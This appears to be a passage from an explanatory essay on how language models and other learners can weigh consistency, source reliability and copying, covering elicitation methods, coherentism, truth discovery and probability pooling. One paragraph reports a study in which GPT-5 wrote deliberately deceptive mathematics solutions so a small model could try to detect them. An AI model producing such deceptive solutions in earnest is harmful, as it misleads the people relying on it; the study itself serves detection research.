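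This method suited Macaw's errors. Macaw answered yes to about 98 per cent of the true claims, but also to so many false ones, such as that a poodle is a bathroom, that only 54 per cent of its yes answers were correct. A rule that nothing can be both a plant and a vertebrate removes many such errors. But the solver also wrongly changed the answer that a rat is not a cat, because many weak rules about traits such as having a tail or catching mice together outweighed a strong one.

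Someone had to write or select all those rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using a second model to estimate whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In the paper's example, the first model's most likely answer for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan is "Tbilisi". The second model detects a conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the first model's second choice, Kabul.

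Mitchell and colleagues' system, ConCoRD, raised Macaw's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920 on questions built from the same collection of facts. When they used the collection's own rules instead of the estimated ones, the answers were slightly more consistent, at 0.934, but less accurate, with an F1 of 0.862.

### Using agreement to find what a model knows

Newer methods use agreement among a model's answers to choose the answers in the first place. Their purpose is elicitation, which means getting a model to give the best answers it is capable of, especially on questions too hard for people to check. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced one called internal coherence maximization. It takes a pile of unlabelled statements and looks for the set of true/false labels with the highest score:

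score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets how much this counts. The program starts with about eight randomly labelled statements. It then picks another statement, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the rest, and resolves any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. Sometimes, mostly early on, it keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. Finally, the developers fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

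On TruthfulQA, this method reached an accuracy of 90.9 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the correct labels. In checking solutions to school mathematics problems, it reached 77.0 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent. It did better than fine-tuning on human labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, by 68.0 per cent to 65.5 per cent.

Removing the check for contradictions made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but when the program compared replies without it, it nearly always ended up giving every statement the same label. Such a check can't identify the truth. It requires the model to accept just one of the claims "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "honesty is more harmless than lying", but either choice satisfies it, so the model has to choose using its existing idea of harmlessness. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined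 the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that several such methods all look for the most probable combination of answers instead of the most probable answer to each question. Suppose 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 per cent put mustard or some other sauce on burgers, and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, with 17.5 per cent choosing each of the four combinations. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35 per cent to 30, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the most common pair is mayonnaise on both. Choosing each sauce separately gives mustard and ketchup, a pair that only 17.5 per cent of people choose.

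Qiu and colleagues prove that using a pretrained model to judge which combinations are probable maximises a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the approach beats its rivals in practice. They also had a model with one billion parameters answer 100 school mathematics questions repeatedly, each time with some of its other answers in view. Its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 46 per cent, but identifying that round would require an answer key.

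Labels can also agree with one another because they follow something other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several methods, including a relative of internal coherence maximization that uses less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They didn't test internal coherence maximization itself. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points when a note beside each mathematics problem said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation made much less difference. When the task was to label which statements from a fact-checking site were correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

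The methods were also about as confident on political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, as they were on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed, because people need such methods most when they have no correct answers to check them against.

Agreement can also help test how firmly a model holds a belief. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that one version of Qwen3 answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 per cent after the researchers added misleading context. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until simulated peers favoured Jacob Palis.

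Xu and colleagues therefore also asked about eight facts related to each main question, such as other details of Viana's career. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. For example, if there were only two related questions, a model that always answered the main question correctly and answered the other two correctly 90 and 40 per cent of the time would score 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

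Misleading peers reduced the models' accuracy on questions they had always answered correctly, but the drop was smaller on questions with high scores. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the top 35 per cent of questions and by 28.8 points on the bottom 35 per cent. For a version that reasons before answering, the drops were 11.3 and 22.6 points. Xu and colleagues also report that training designed to keep beliefs stable across contexts made newly learned facts about 30 per cent less brittle. But their score counts correct answers, so it measures a model's accuracy on questions related to a fact as well as the consistency of its answers. A model with a perfectly coherent set of false beliefs would score zero, and nobody can calculate the score without knowing the right answers.

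### Does coherence make a belief likelier to be true?

Philosophers have long argued over a similar question. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its fit with other beliefs. Most modern coherentists don't claim that this fit makes beliefs true, so they have to explain why it should be a sign of truth, given that fiction can be coherent too.

C. I. Lewis gave the classic answer in 1946. He imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Any one witness gives little reason to believe the story, but their agreement can make it highly probable.

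Suppose a getaway car had one of 100 equally likely number plates. Each witness names the right plate with probability 0.2, and otherwise picks one of the 99 wrong ones at random, so that each wrong plate has a probability of about 0.008. The odds that a plate named by n witnesses is the right one are

(1/99) × (0.2/0.0081)ⁿ

If one witness makes a claim, the probability that it is true is 0.20. If two witnesses agree, it rises to 0.86, and with three it reaches 0.99, because independent witnesses rarely make the same mistake. But if the second and third witnesses just repeat the first, the probability stays at 0.20. And if all the witnesses are guessing, each with a 1 per cent chance of being right, it is 0.01 even when they agree. So agreement is evidence when the sources are independent and each is more reliable than a guess.

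Erik Olsson proved that, even under these conditions, no informative measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a similar result. Olsson reviews the debate in *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (2025).

The difficulty already appears with two independent witnesses who both assert a claim. Let h be the probability of the claim before they speak. Each witness has a probability r of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise he knows nothing, and asserts the claim with probability h whether or not it is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim after both assert it is

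(r + (1 − r)h)² / [(r + (1 − r)h)² + h(1 − h)(1 − r)²]

| Chance that a witness is reliable | Claim with prior probability 0.1 | Claim with prior probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

If the witnesses are probably unreliable, the claim that was more likely before their reports is still more likely afterward. If they have an even chance of being reliable, the order reverses, because two people are unlikely to make the same surprising claim by chance. A measure of coherence depends on the claims and their prior probabilities, which are the same in both rows, so it ranks the claims the same way in both and is wrong in one. Bovens and Hartmann's result holds even for sets of claims that have the same prior probability of all being true.

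These proofs don't refute Lewis's point, but the value of agreement depends on how reliable the sources are, and coherence alone can't reveal that. Agreement among a language model's answers is also weak evidence, because asking it the same question 30 times is like questioning one witness 30 times. This is why Qwen3's perfect record was so fragile. Its answers to different questions are somewhat better evidence because they may come from different authors, but the same parameters produce them all.

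Qiu and colleagues argue that what a pretrained model has already learned helps it reject coherent falsehoods. A conspiracy theory may be consistent with itself, but it conflicts with most of the training text, so the model gives it a low probability in combination with everything else. In their experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities on their own, but the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much related solutions helped the small model predict one another. Qiu and colleagues note that GPT-5 produced these deceptions on request, and that naturally occurring ones may be harder to catch.

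This reply works well for fringe theories, but it is much weaker for popular misconceptions and coordinated falsehoods, because the training text supports them. In Krestnikov's networks, correct answers had no advantage over most false rules that were applied consistently, and a search for coherence has no obvious way to do better on the same text.

Repair is therefore most likely to help when a model's errors are scattered and most of the beliefs connected to them are true. The pine and most of Macaw's mistakes fit this description. Repair can do harm when the model is more confident of an error than of the truths that contradict it, as with the whale. A developer can reduce that risk by adding information from outside the model. After the first tenth of the questions, Kassner and colleagues had a person correct the false beliefs in their system, about six on average. By the end, accuracy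 and consistency had each risen by two points more than those corrections contributed directly.

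## How much weight a source deserves

Since coherence can't show which sources are reliable, a learner needs some other ground for trusting one source more than another.

### Trust by default or trust with grounds

Philosophers disagree about when testimony, meaning what other people say or write, justifies a belief. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a listener may believe what she hears unless she has a reason to doubt it.

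The best argument for reductionism is that non-reductionism permits gullibility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, someone reads a claim by an unknown blogger on an arbitrary website. She knows nothing against him, so under non-reductionism she may believe him, which seems irresponsible. Non-reductionists reply that people unconsciously watch for signs of unreliability all the time.

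The best argument for non-reductionism is that hardly anyone has the reasons that reductionism demands. In *Social Epistemology*, Rowley quotes Reid's view that most people couldn't find reasons for believing a thousandth of what others tell them. Checking what Alice says about history usually means asking Bill, and checking what Bill says means asking someone else. Three-year-olds have checked almost nothing, yet they seem justified in believing their parents.

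A pretrained language model is in a worse position than the three-year-old, because it has almost nothing but testimony. It can check some things itself, such as whether a source's sums add up or its statements contradict each other, but it can't go and look at the Arctic ice. Strict reductionism would leave it with logic, arithmetic and facts about who wrote what. Non-reductionism also gives it little help with disputed questions, where every claim comes with a counterclaim that is a reason to doubt it. The non-reductionist default of trust then settles only undisputed claims, including new fabrications that nobody has denied yet.

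Rowley thinks the most promising reply for reductionists is that our experience of testimony is best explained by much of it being true. A language model could reason this way from the pattern of agreement in its training text, but it would need a starting assumption. Suppose each source answers a set of yes/no questions and gets 80 per cent right. Their answers would fit equally well if the correct answer to every question were the opposite and each source got 20 per cent right, so no amount of agreement would let the model tell which case it was in.

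The learner therefore has to begin with a small amount of default trust, presuming that sources are right more often than wrong. It can then look for reasons to trust some sources more than others. Elizabeth Fricker has proposed a similar compromise for people, in which young children may trust by default but adults need reasons.

### How the evidence adds up

Suppose a source answers yes/no questions correctly with probability r, whichever answer is correct. It is then r/(1 − r) times as likely to assert a claim that is true as one that is false. By Bayes' rule, its assertion multiplies the odds of the claim by that ratio, and its denial divides them by it. If the sources err independently, their effects add up on a logarithmic scale:

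log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ ± log(r/(1 − r))

The sign is plus for each source that asserts the claim and minus for each that denies it. A source with r = 0.5 contributes nothing.

If a claim has even prior odds and one source with a reliability of 0.95 asserts it, the odds rise to 0.95/0.05, or 19. If five sources, each with a reliability of 0.6, deny it, each divides the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The final odds are 19/1.5⁵, or about 2.5, a probability of 0.71.

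| Who denies the claim | Share of sources asserting it | Probability by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Eight independent sources | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Eight sources repeating one original | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The middle column is what a frequency-matching network would give if each source wrote one passage. It is too low in every row. But enough independent weak sources can outweigh a strong one, as the second row shows. In the last row the eight denials count as one, so the odds are 19/1.5.

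The final probability also depends on the prior. If the claim had started with a probability of 1 per cent, the first row would have ended at about 2.5 per cent.

The rule fails if the learner treats any source as infallible. A source with r = 1 has infinite weight, so when two such sources contradict each other, the rule has to subtract infinity from infinity. People do something similar with sources they trust, because they can't examine every reason a claim might be false. *A Practical Guide to Updating Beliefs from Contradictory Evidence* (Sadler, 2019) studies people who treat the claims of trusted sources as direct observations, and proves an impossibility theorem showing that they have no obvious best way to update when those sources conflict. A learner can avoid the problem by keeping r strictly between 0 and 1.

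### Why a large majority can be wrong

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting majorities, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and they err independently. Then the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and its probability of being right approaches one. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority among five voters is right 68 per cent of the time, and the majority among 101 voters about 98 per cent.

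Independence is the weak point, because voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. They may have read the same misleading report or learned the same faulty method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this is hard to fix. Looking only at cases with the same shared influences restores independence, since the remaining errors are then unrelated. But in some of those cases the shared evidence is misleading, and the voters are probably wrong more often than right.

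For example, suppose the evidence is clear on 40 per cent of questions, and each source gets those right with probability 0.9. On the other 60 per cent the evidence is misleading, and each source is right with probability 0.4. A single source is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of 101 sources is right only about 41 per cent of the time, because it is almost always right about the clear questions and almost always wrong about the others.

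Even a little copying can also make the majority view much less reliable. Suppose a great many sources would each be right 60 per cent of the time on their own, but each has a probability q of repeating a famous source instead. When the famous source is wrong, the share of correct answers is 0.6 × (1 − q). If q is more than one sixth, that share is less than half, so the majority repeats every mistake the famous source makes.

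One way to measure the loss is the effective number of independent sources. If k sources are equally reliable and every pair of them has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the average of their answers varies as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this to nine language models that act as judges and found an average correlation of 0.391, so together they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. This is not very surprising, since, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out, such judges share pretraining data, model families and later training.

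The effective number of sources also gives a rough correction to the log-odds rule. If the errors of the eight sources that denied the claim had a correlation of 0.2, those sources would count as 3.3 instead of eight, and the claim's probability would be about 0.83. But measuring that correlation requires knowing which answers are wrong.

### Learning reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) faced this problem with patient records. Their method, described in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimates how often each observer makes mistakes when nobody knows the true answers. Given a guess at each observer's error rates, it calculates how probable each possible answer is. It then uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

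Computer scientists who apply the idea to databases and websites call it truth discovery. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) state its principle that sources that often give true information are reliable, and information from reliable sources is probably true. This is circular in the same way as the case of Alice and Bill, but the method solves for every source's reliability at once.

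*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which five websites list where five computer scientists work. Site 1 is always right. Sites 4 and 5 copy Site 3, and Site 5 adds a mistake of its own.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
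| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

We start with only the first three sites. Voting settles every question except Carey's employer, on which all three disagree. To break the tie, we first give each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. Site 1's answers then have probabilities of 2/3, 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 2/3. Their average, 0.67, is the first estimate of the site's accuracy. The same calculation gives 0.60 for Site 2 and 0.53 for Site 3.

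Now suppose each question has five possible wrong answers, and a site that makes a mistake is equally likely to give any of them. A site with accuracy A is then 5A/(1 − A) times as likely to give a particular answer when it is true as when it is false. This ratio is 10 for Site 1, 7.5 for Site 2 and 5.7 for Site 3. The probability that Carey works at Irvine is therefore 10/(10 + 7.5 + 5.7 + 3), or 0.38, where the 3 stands for the three possible answers that no site gave. The probability is 0.29 for AT&T and 0.22 for BEA. Recalculating all the answers this way raises Site 1's estimated accuracy to 0.79, and in the next round the probability of Irvine rises to 0.56.

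The same calculation goes badly wrong with all five sites:

| | True accuracy | Estimates from three sites (rounds 1, 2) | Estimates from five sites (rounds 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1.0 | 0.67, 0.79 | 0.52, 0.41 |
| Site 2 | 0.6 | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.44, 0.21 |
| Site 3 | 0.4 | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.68, 0.98 |
| Site 4 | 0.4 | | 0.68, 0.98 |
| Site 5 | 0.2 | | 0.60, 0.79 |

Sites 3, 4 and 5 outvote the others about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. The method therefore rates these three sites as accurate, gives their answers more weight, and so rates them higher still. By the second round, it rates the only perfect site at 0.41 and the original source of the errors at 0.98. Simple voting would get the same three answers wrong, but it wouldn't assign them near-certainty.

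More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that sources err independently given the true answer. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that without this assumption, the usual way of identifying the error rates is unavailable, and the data narrow them only to a range.

Even the survey's own example needs outside information to reach the right answer. In it, three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of them say Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and truth discovery supposedly overrules them in favour of Hawaii. But the source that says Hawaii and one of the sources that say Kenya agree with each other about three politicians, and each agrees with the remaining source about one. A method that starts by treating all sources and questions alike therefore can't rate either of these two above the other, so Kenya should win by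 two votes to one.

A few known answers can break such a tie. The survey reports that even a small set improves the results. This matters most when good sources are rare. In one task the survey describes, 62 per cent of the correct answers came from only one or two of 18 systems.

### Finding the copies

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava detect copying mainly from shared mistakes. Two good sources often agree because both are right, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

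Suppose two sources are each right 80 per cent of the time, every question has ten possible wrong answers, and a source that copies takes 80 per cent of its answers from the other. Independent sources both give the right answer with probability 0.64. If one copies the other, the probability is 0.77, so a shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2. Independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2/10, or 0.004. If one copies the other, the probability is 0.16. A shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 40, and two shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than ten shared right answers.

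The method then reduces a suspected copier's vote. A site with an even chance of being a copier counts for 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6 of a vote. The method has to check for copying from the first round, because once a bloc has won the vote, its shared mistakes look like correct answers.

Voting, or picking the author list that the most shops gave, was right for 71 per cent of a sample of books from 877 online bookshops. Estimating each shop's accuracy raised this to 79 per cent, checking for copying between shops instead raised it to 83 per cent, and doing both raised it to 87 per cent. The shops that others copied often weren't especially accurate, and voting among the ten most copied was right for only 58 per cent.

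Methods that estimate how reliable sources are can do worse than simple voting if they don't check for copying. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, collected departure times, gates and similar flight details from 38 websites in December 2011, and used the airlines' own sites as the answer key. One group of five sites shared data that was 71 per cent accurate, and another group of four shared data that was 53 per cent accurate. On the day the researchers studied most closely, simple voting got 86.4 per cent of the details right. Of 14 methods that estimated reliability without looking for copies, 11 did worse than voting, and the worst got 71 per cent. The method that looked for copies got 94.3 per cent.

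Every method beat voting when the researchers supplied the sites' true accuracies, so the weighting was sound and the methods' estimates of accuracy were at fault. On stock-market data, copy detection did slightly worse than voting because it treated figures very close to the truth as errors and sites that shared them as copiers. It also can't easily spot sites that copy from a good source, since the copier and the source share few mistakes.

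### Google's attempt to score the web

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied truth discovery to web pages. Sixteen programs at Google had extracted 2.8 billion simple claims, such as a person's nationality, from more than two billion pages. The researchers defined a page's trustworthiness as the probability that a claim on it is correct, and estimated it for 119 million pages.

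The extraction programs introduced many more errors than the pages contained. A method that ignored this would underrate a page that correctly gives Obama's nationality as American if a program misread it as Kenyan. The researchers therefore estimated the reliability of the programs and the pages separately. They also combined pages from the same website when each yielded only a few facts. Rating the writers in a training corpus would involve the same difficulty, since most people write too little for anyone to estimate their accuracy individually.

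The trust scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. The researchers also manually checked 100 websites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score above 0.5.

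Google's experiment shows that a developer could estimate reliability on a large scale, at least for simple facts. But the researchers did not account for sources copying each other, because nobody had managed to detect copying across billions of pages. The scores could therefore have the same flaw as the flight methods, and a widely copied error could make the sources that repeat it look trustworthy.

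### When one number per source isn't enough

A source's reliability usually depends on the subject. Philosophers use this point to argue that testimony in general cannot be reliable or unreliable, since a friend may be an excellent guide to her own taste in music and a poor one to politics. In the stock data, Bloomberg was right 83 per cent of the time and Yahoo! Finance 93 per cent, possibly because Bloomberg defined a few statistics differently, which is no reason to doubt its closing prices. Over a month of data, estimating reliability separately for each kind of fact raised one method's accuracy from 93.2 to 94.1 per cent on stocks and from 86.6 to 95.6 per cent on flights.

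However, finer divisions leave less evidence for each estimate, so a learner should divide a source's record only where there are enough claims to judge. It should also allow for the difficulty of the questions, or it will penalise specialists for attempting hard ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a method that sets the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the source's ability and β is how easy the question is. If α is 2, the source is right 88 per cent of the time when β is 1, but only 55 per cent when β is 0.1.

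Some sources are biased towards one answer. A restaurant guide that depends on advertising might call 95 per cent of good restaurants good, but also 90 per cent of bad ones. Its praise is then very weak evidence, multiplying the odds that a restaurant is good by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, while its criticism doubles the odds that a restaurant is bad. Dawid and Skene's method can account for this bias because it estimates a separate error rate for each true answer.

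A source that always lies about yes/no questions is as useful as one that always tells the truth, if the learner knows it always lies. In the log-odds rule, an assertion from a source with a reliability of 0.1 has negative weight and divides the odds of the claim by nine. With more than two possible answers, a known lie helps less because it rules out only one of them.

Selective liars are more dangerous. Suppose a website that sells joint supplements makes 100 claims about health. Of these, 95 are true, and the five false ones are all about its product. If a learner gave the site a single reliability of 0.95, it would multiply the odds of each false claim by 19. The usual model can't represent this kind of source because it assumes that each source behaves the same way throughout, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes. A learner should therefore judge claims that benefit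 a source separately from the source's other claims, even if it has never caught the source lying.

A surprising claim should lower trust in the source that makes it. The method of Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava does this by calculating a source's accuracy as the average probability of its claims. Suppose an unfamiliar source is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 95 per cent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The source then asserts something with a prior probability of 1 per cent. A guesser would assert this half the time, but an expert only 5.9 per cent of the time, so the probability that the source is an expert falls from 0.5 to 0.11. The claim's probability rises only to 2.6 per cent.

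Like the small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, a learner that does this also penalises a specialist who corrects a popular error, especially if the 1 per cent came from counting how many people repeat the error. If the specialist's claim later proves true, the probability that its source is an expert should rise to 0.66, above its starting value. A learner can make that correction only if it has stored the reason it lowered its trust. If it stored only the lower score, it would continue to distrust the specialist because of a claim that was correct.

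## How to combine probabilities from several sources

Many sources give the probability of a claim instead of asserting or denying it, as when a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Theorists use the term "opinion pooling" for combining such probabilities. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) compare three pooling methods, which give different answers even when there are only two sources and one yes/no claim.

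### Three rules, three answers

Let the sources give the claim probabilities p₁ and p₂, write o = p/(1 − p) for the odds that go with a probability, and let w be the weight on the first source. Then

linear pool: p = w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂

logarithmic pool: o = o₁^w × o₂^(1 − w)

multiplicative pool: o = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

In the last formula, π is the probability of the claim before either source had any evidence. The logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of the sources' log-odds, while the multiplicative pool adds them, as does the rule for weighing sources that only assert or deny a claim.

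Suppose two equally weighted sources give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, and π is one half. The linear pool is 0.55. The odds are 3/7 and 4, and their product is 1.71, so the multiplicative pool is 1.71/2.71, or 0.63. The square root of the product is 1.31, so the logarithmic pool is 1.31/2.31, or 0.57.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each answer is correct. The average, 0.55, is right if the two numbers describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, a user who asks about "Cambridge" may mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the claim has a probability of 0.3 for one city and 0.8 for the other, and the user is equally likely to mean either, its probability is 0.55.

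The answer 0.63 is right if the sources have separate evidence about the same case, such as a photograph and a written description, and each has correctly judged what its own evidence implies. The answer 0.57 is right if the sources have separate evidence but both exaggerate it by doubling their log-odds. Without the exaggeration, they would have said 0.40 and 0.67, and multiplying the corresponding odds gives 0.57. Dietrich and List also recommend the logarithmic pool for sources that have the same evidence and interpret it differently.

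Multiplying the sources' odds gives the wrong answer if it leaves out the starting probability, π. If π is 0.3, a source that gives 0.3 adds no information, so the combined probability should be the other source's 0.8. The formula gives 0.8, but without its last factor, which accounts for π, it would give 0.63.

### Merging outcomes

Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the sources' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. One drawback is that the pooled probability of an outcome can depend on how the other outcomes are divided. For example, the chance of a dry day can change depending on whether forecasters divide tomorrow's weather into dry, rainy and snowy or just into dry and wet, though it shouldn't.

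| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Source 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The geometric means are 0.5, 0.07 and 0.07, which sum to 0.64, so the pooled probability of a dry day is 0.5/0.64, or 0.78. If the sources had reported only "dry" and "wet", each would have given 0.5 to both, and the pooled probabilities would also have been 0.5. The higher figure is sometimes right. If one source has evidence that nearly rules out snow and the other has separate evidence that nearly rules out rain, a dry day is more likely than either source reports.

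The linear pool avoids the problem because its probability for "dry" depends only on the probabilities the sources give for "dry". Theorists proved in the early 1980s that, with three or more outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that treat every claim separately and also adopt the sources' probabilities whenever all the sources give the same ones. For yes/no judgments on claims with many logical connections between them, similar conditions allow only dictatorships, which always adopt the judgments of one particular source. Reporting probabilities therefore avoids the impossibility theorems, but only if they are combined by averaging. Pooling log-odds claim by claim in the weather example gives 0.50, 0.09 and 0.09, which sum to 0.68 instead of 1.

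When averaging, a source's weight must be the same for every claim, even if its reliability varies by subject. If a learner took each probability from the source it trusts most on that subject, such as Source 1 for rain and Source 2 for snow, it could end up with 0.49 for rain, 0.49 for snow and 0.50 for dry, which add up to 1.48 instead of 1. A source's weight can safely vary only between claims that have no logical connection.

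### Learning something new

Logarithmic pooling has an advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose two sources assign a claim probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, and a new report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A learner can pool the two probabilities and then update the result on the report, or update each probability first and then pool them.

| | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
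|---|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update the result | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Both sources update, then pool | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Only Source 1 updates, then pool | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

When both sources see the report, the logarithmic pool gives 0.84 whether we combine their probabilities before or after updating on it. This property is called external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List point out that without it, someone could influence the result by choosing when to release information.

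The linear pool fails because its weights stay fixed. Suppose the report has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Source 1 gave the report a probability of 0.38, and Source 2 gave it 0.68. Source 2 predicted the report better, so its weight should rise from 0.5 to 0.64. With the new weights, the average of the updated opinions is 0.83, the same as pooling first and then updating. A network that matches frequencies adjusts its weights in this way, since a new sentence in the prompt changes how likely each source is to have written the prompt.

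The multiplicative pool reaches 0.96 because it counts the report twice when both sources have seen it. If only one source sees the report before pooling, the pool gives a consistent answer. Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pools are the only rules with this property for every source and all such evidence.

They conclude that linear pooling may be a fair procedure but is unjustified as a way of using evidence. That seems too harsh, because in the Cambridge example the average is exactly the probability that the evidence supports.

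### Why averages are too cautious

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes two experts who start from the same probability of one half. Suppose each then sees some evidence and raises their probability to two thirds. If they saw the same evidence, the combined probability should also be two thirds. If they saw separate evidence, each piece doubled the odds, so the combined odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 0.8. Linear and logarithmic pooling both give two thirds in either case.

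Averaging generally makes probabilities too cautious. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if every forecast has some weight. Suppose two sources start from even odds and each gets a separate signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, so each gives a calibrated probability of 0.8 or 0.2. When both give 0.8, the average is 0.8, but the combined odds are 16 to 1, so the claim is true 94 per cent of the time.

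The proof is short. Let Y be 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, let E stand for the average over many claims, and let q be the linear pool. Any calibrated forecast p satisfies E[pY] = E[p²]. Applying this to p₁ and p₂ gives

E[qY] − E[q²] = w(1 − w) E[(p₁ − p₂)²]

If q were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive unless the two forecasts always agree. A positive value means that, on the whole, claims are true more often than q suggests when q is high and less often when q is low, so the average is underconfident.

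The proof doesn't assume that the sources have separate evidence. As long as the forecasts are calibrated and sometimes differ, moving their average closer to 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing, can improve it. Ranjan and Gneiting do this by passing the average through an adjustable curve. Another common method multiplies the average log-odds by a number γ greater than one. For two sources and even starting odds, γ = 1 gives the logarithmic pool and γ = 2 gives the multiplicative pool.

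The starting probability also determines whether extremizing should raise or lower the combined probability. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) defines extremizing as a move away from the average outcome, which for yes/no claims is the base rate. Suppose only 10 per cent of claims of a certain kind are true, and two sources with separate evidence each give such a claim a probability of 0.3. Moving towards the nearest extreme, 0, would lower the probability, even though both sources have found evidence for the claim. Multiplying the odds and correcting for the base rate raises it to 0.62.

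Extremizing has improved forecasts, including those of international events. But *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) calls the usual techniques ad hoc, because they correct an average that doesn't match how the forecasts arose, without explaining why that much correction is needed. The paper's explanation is that forecasters have different information.

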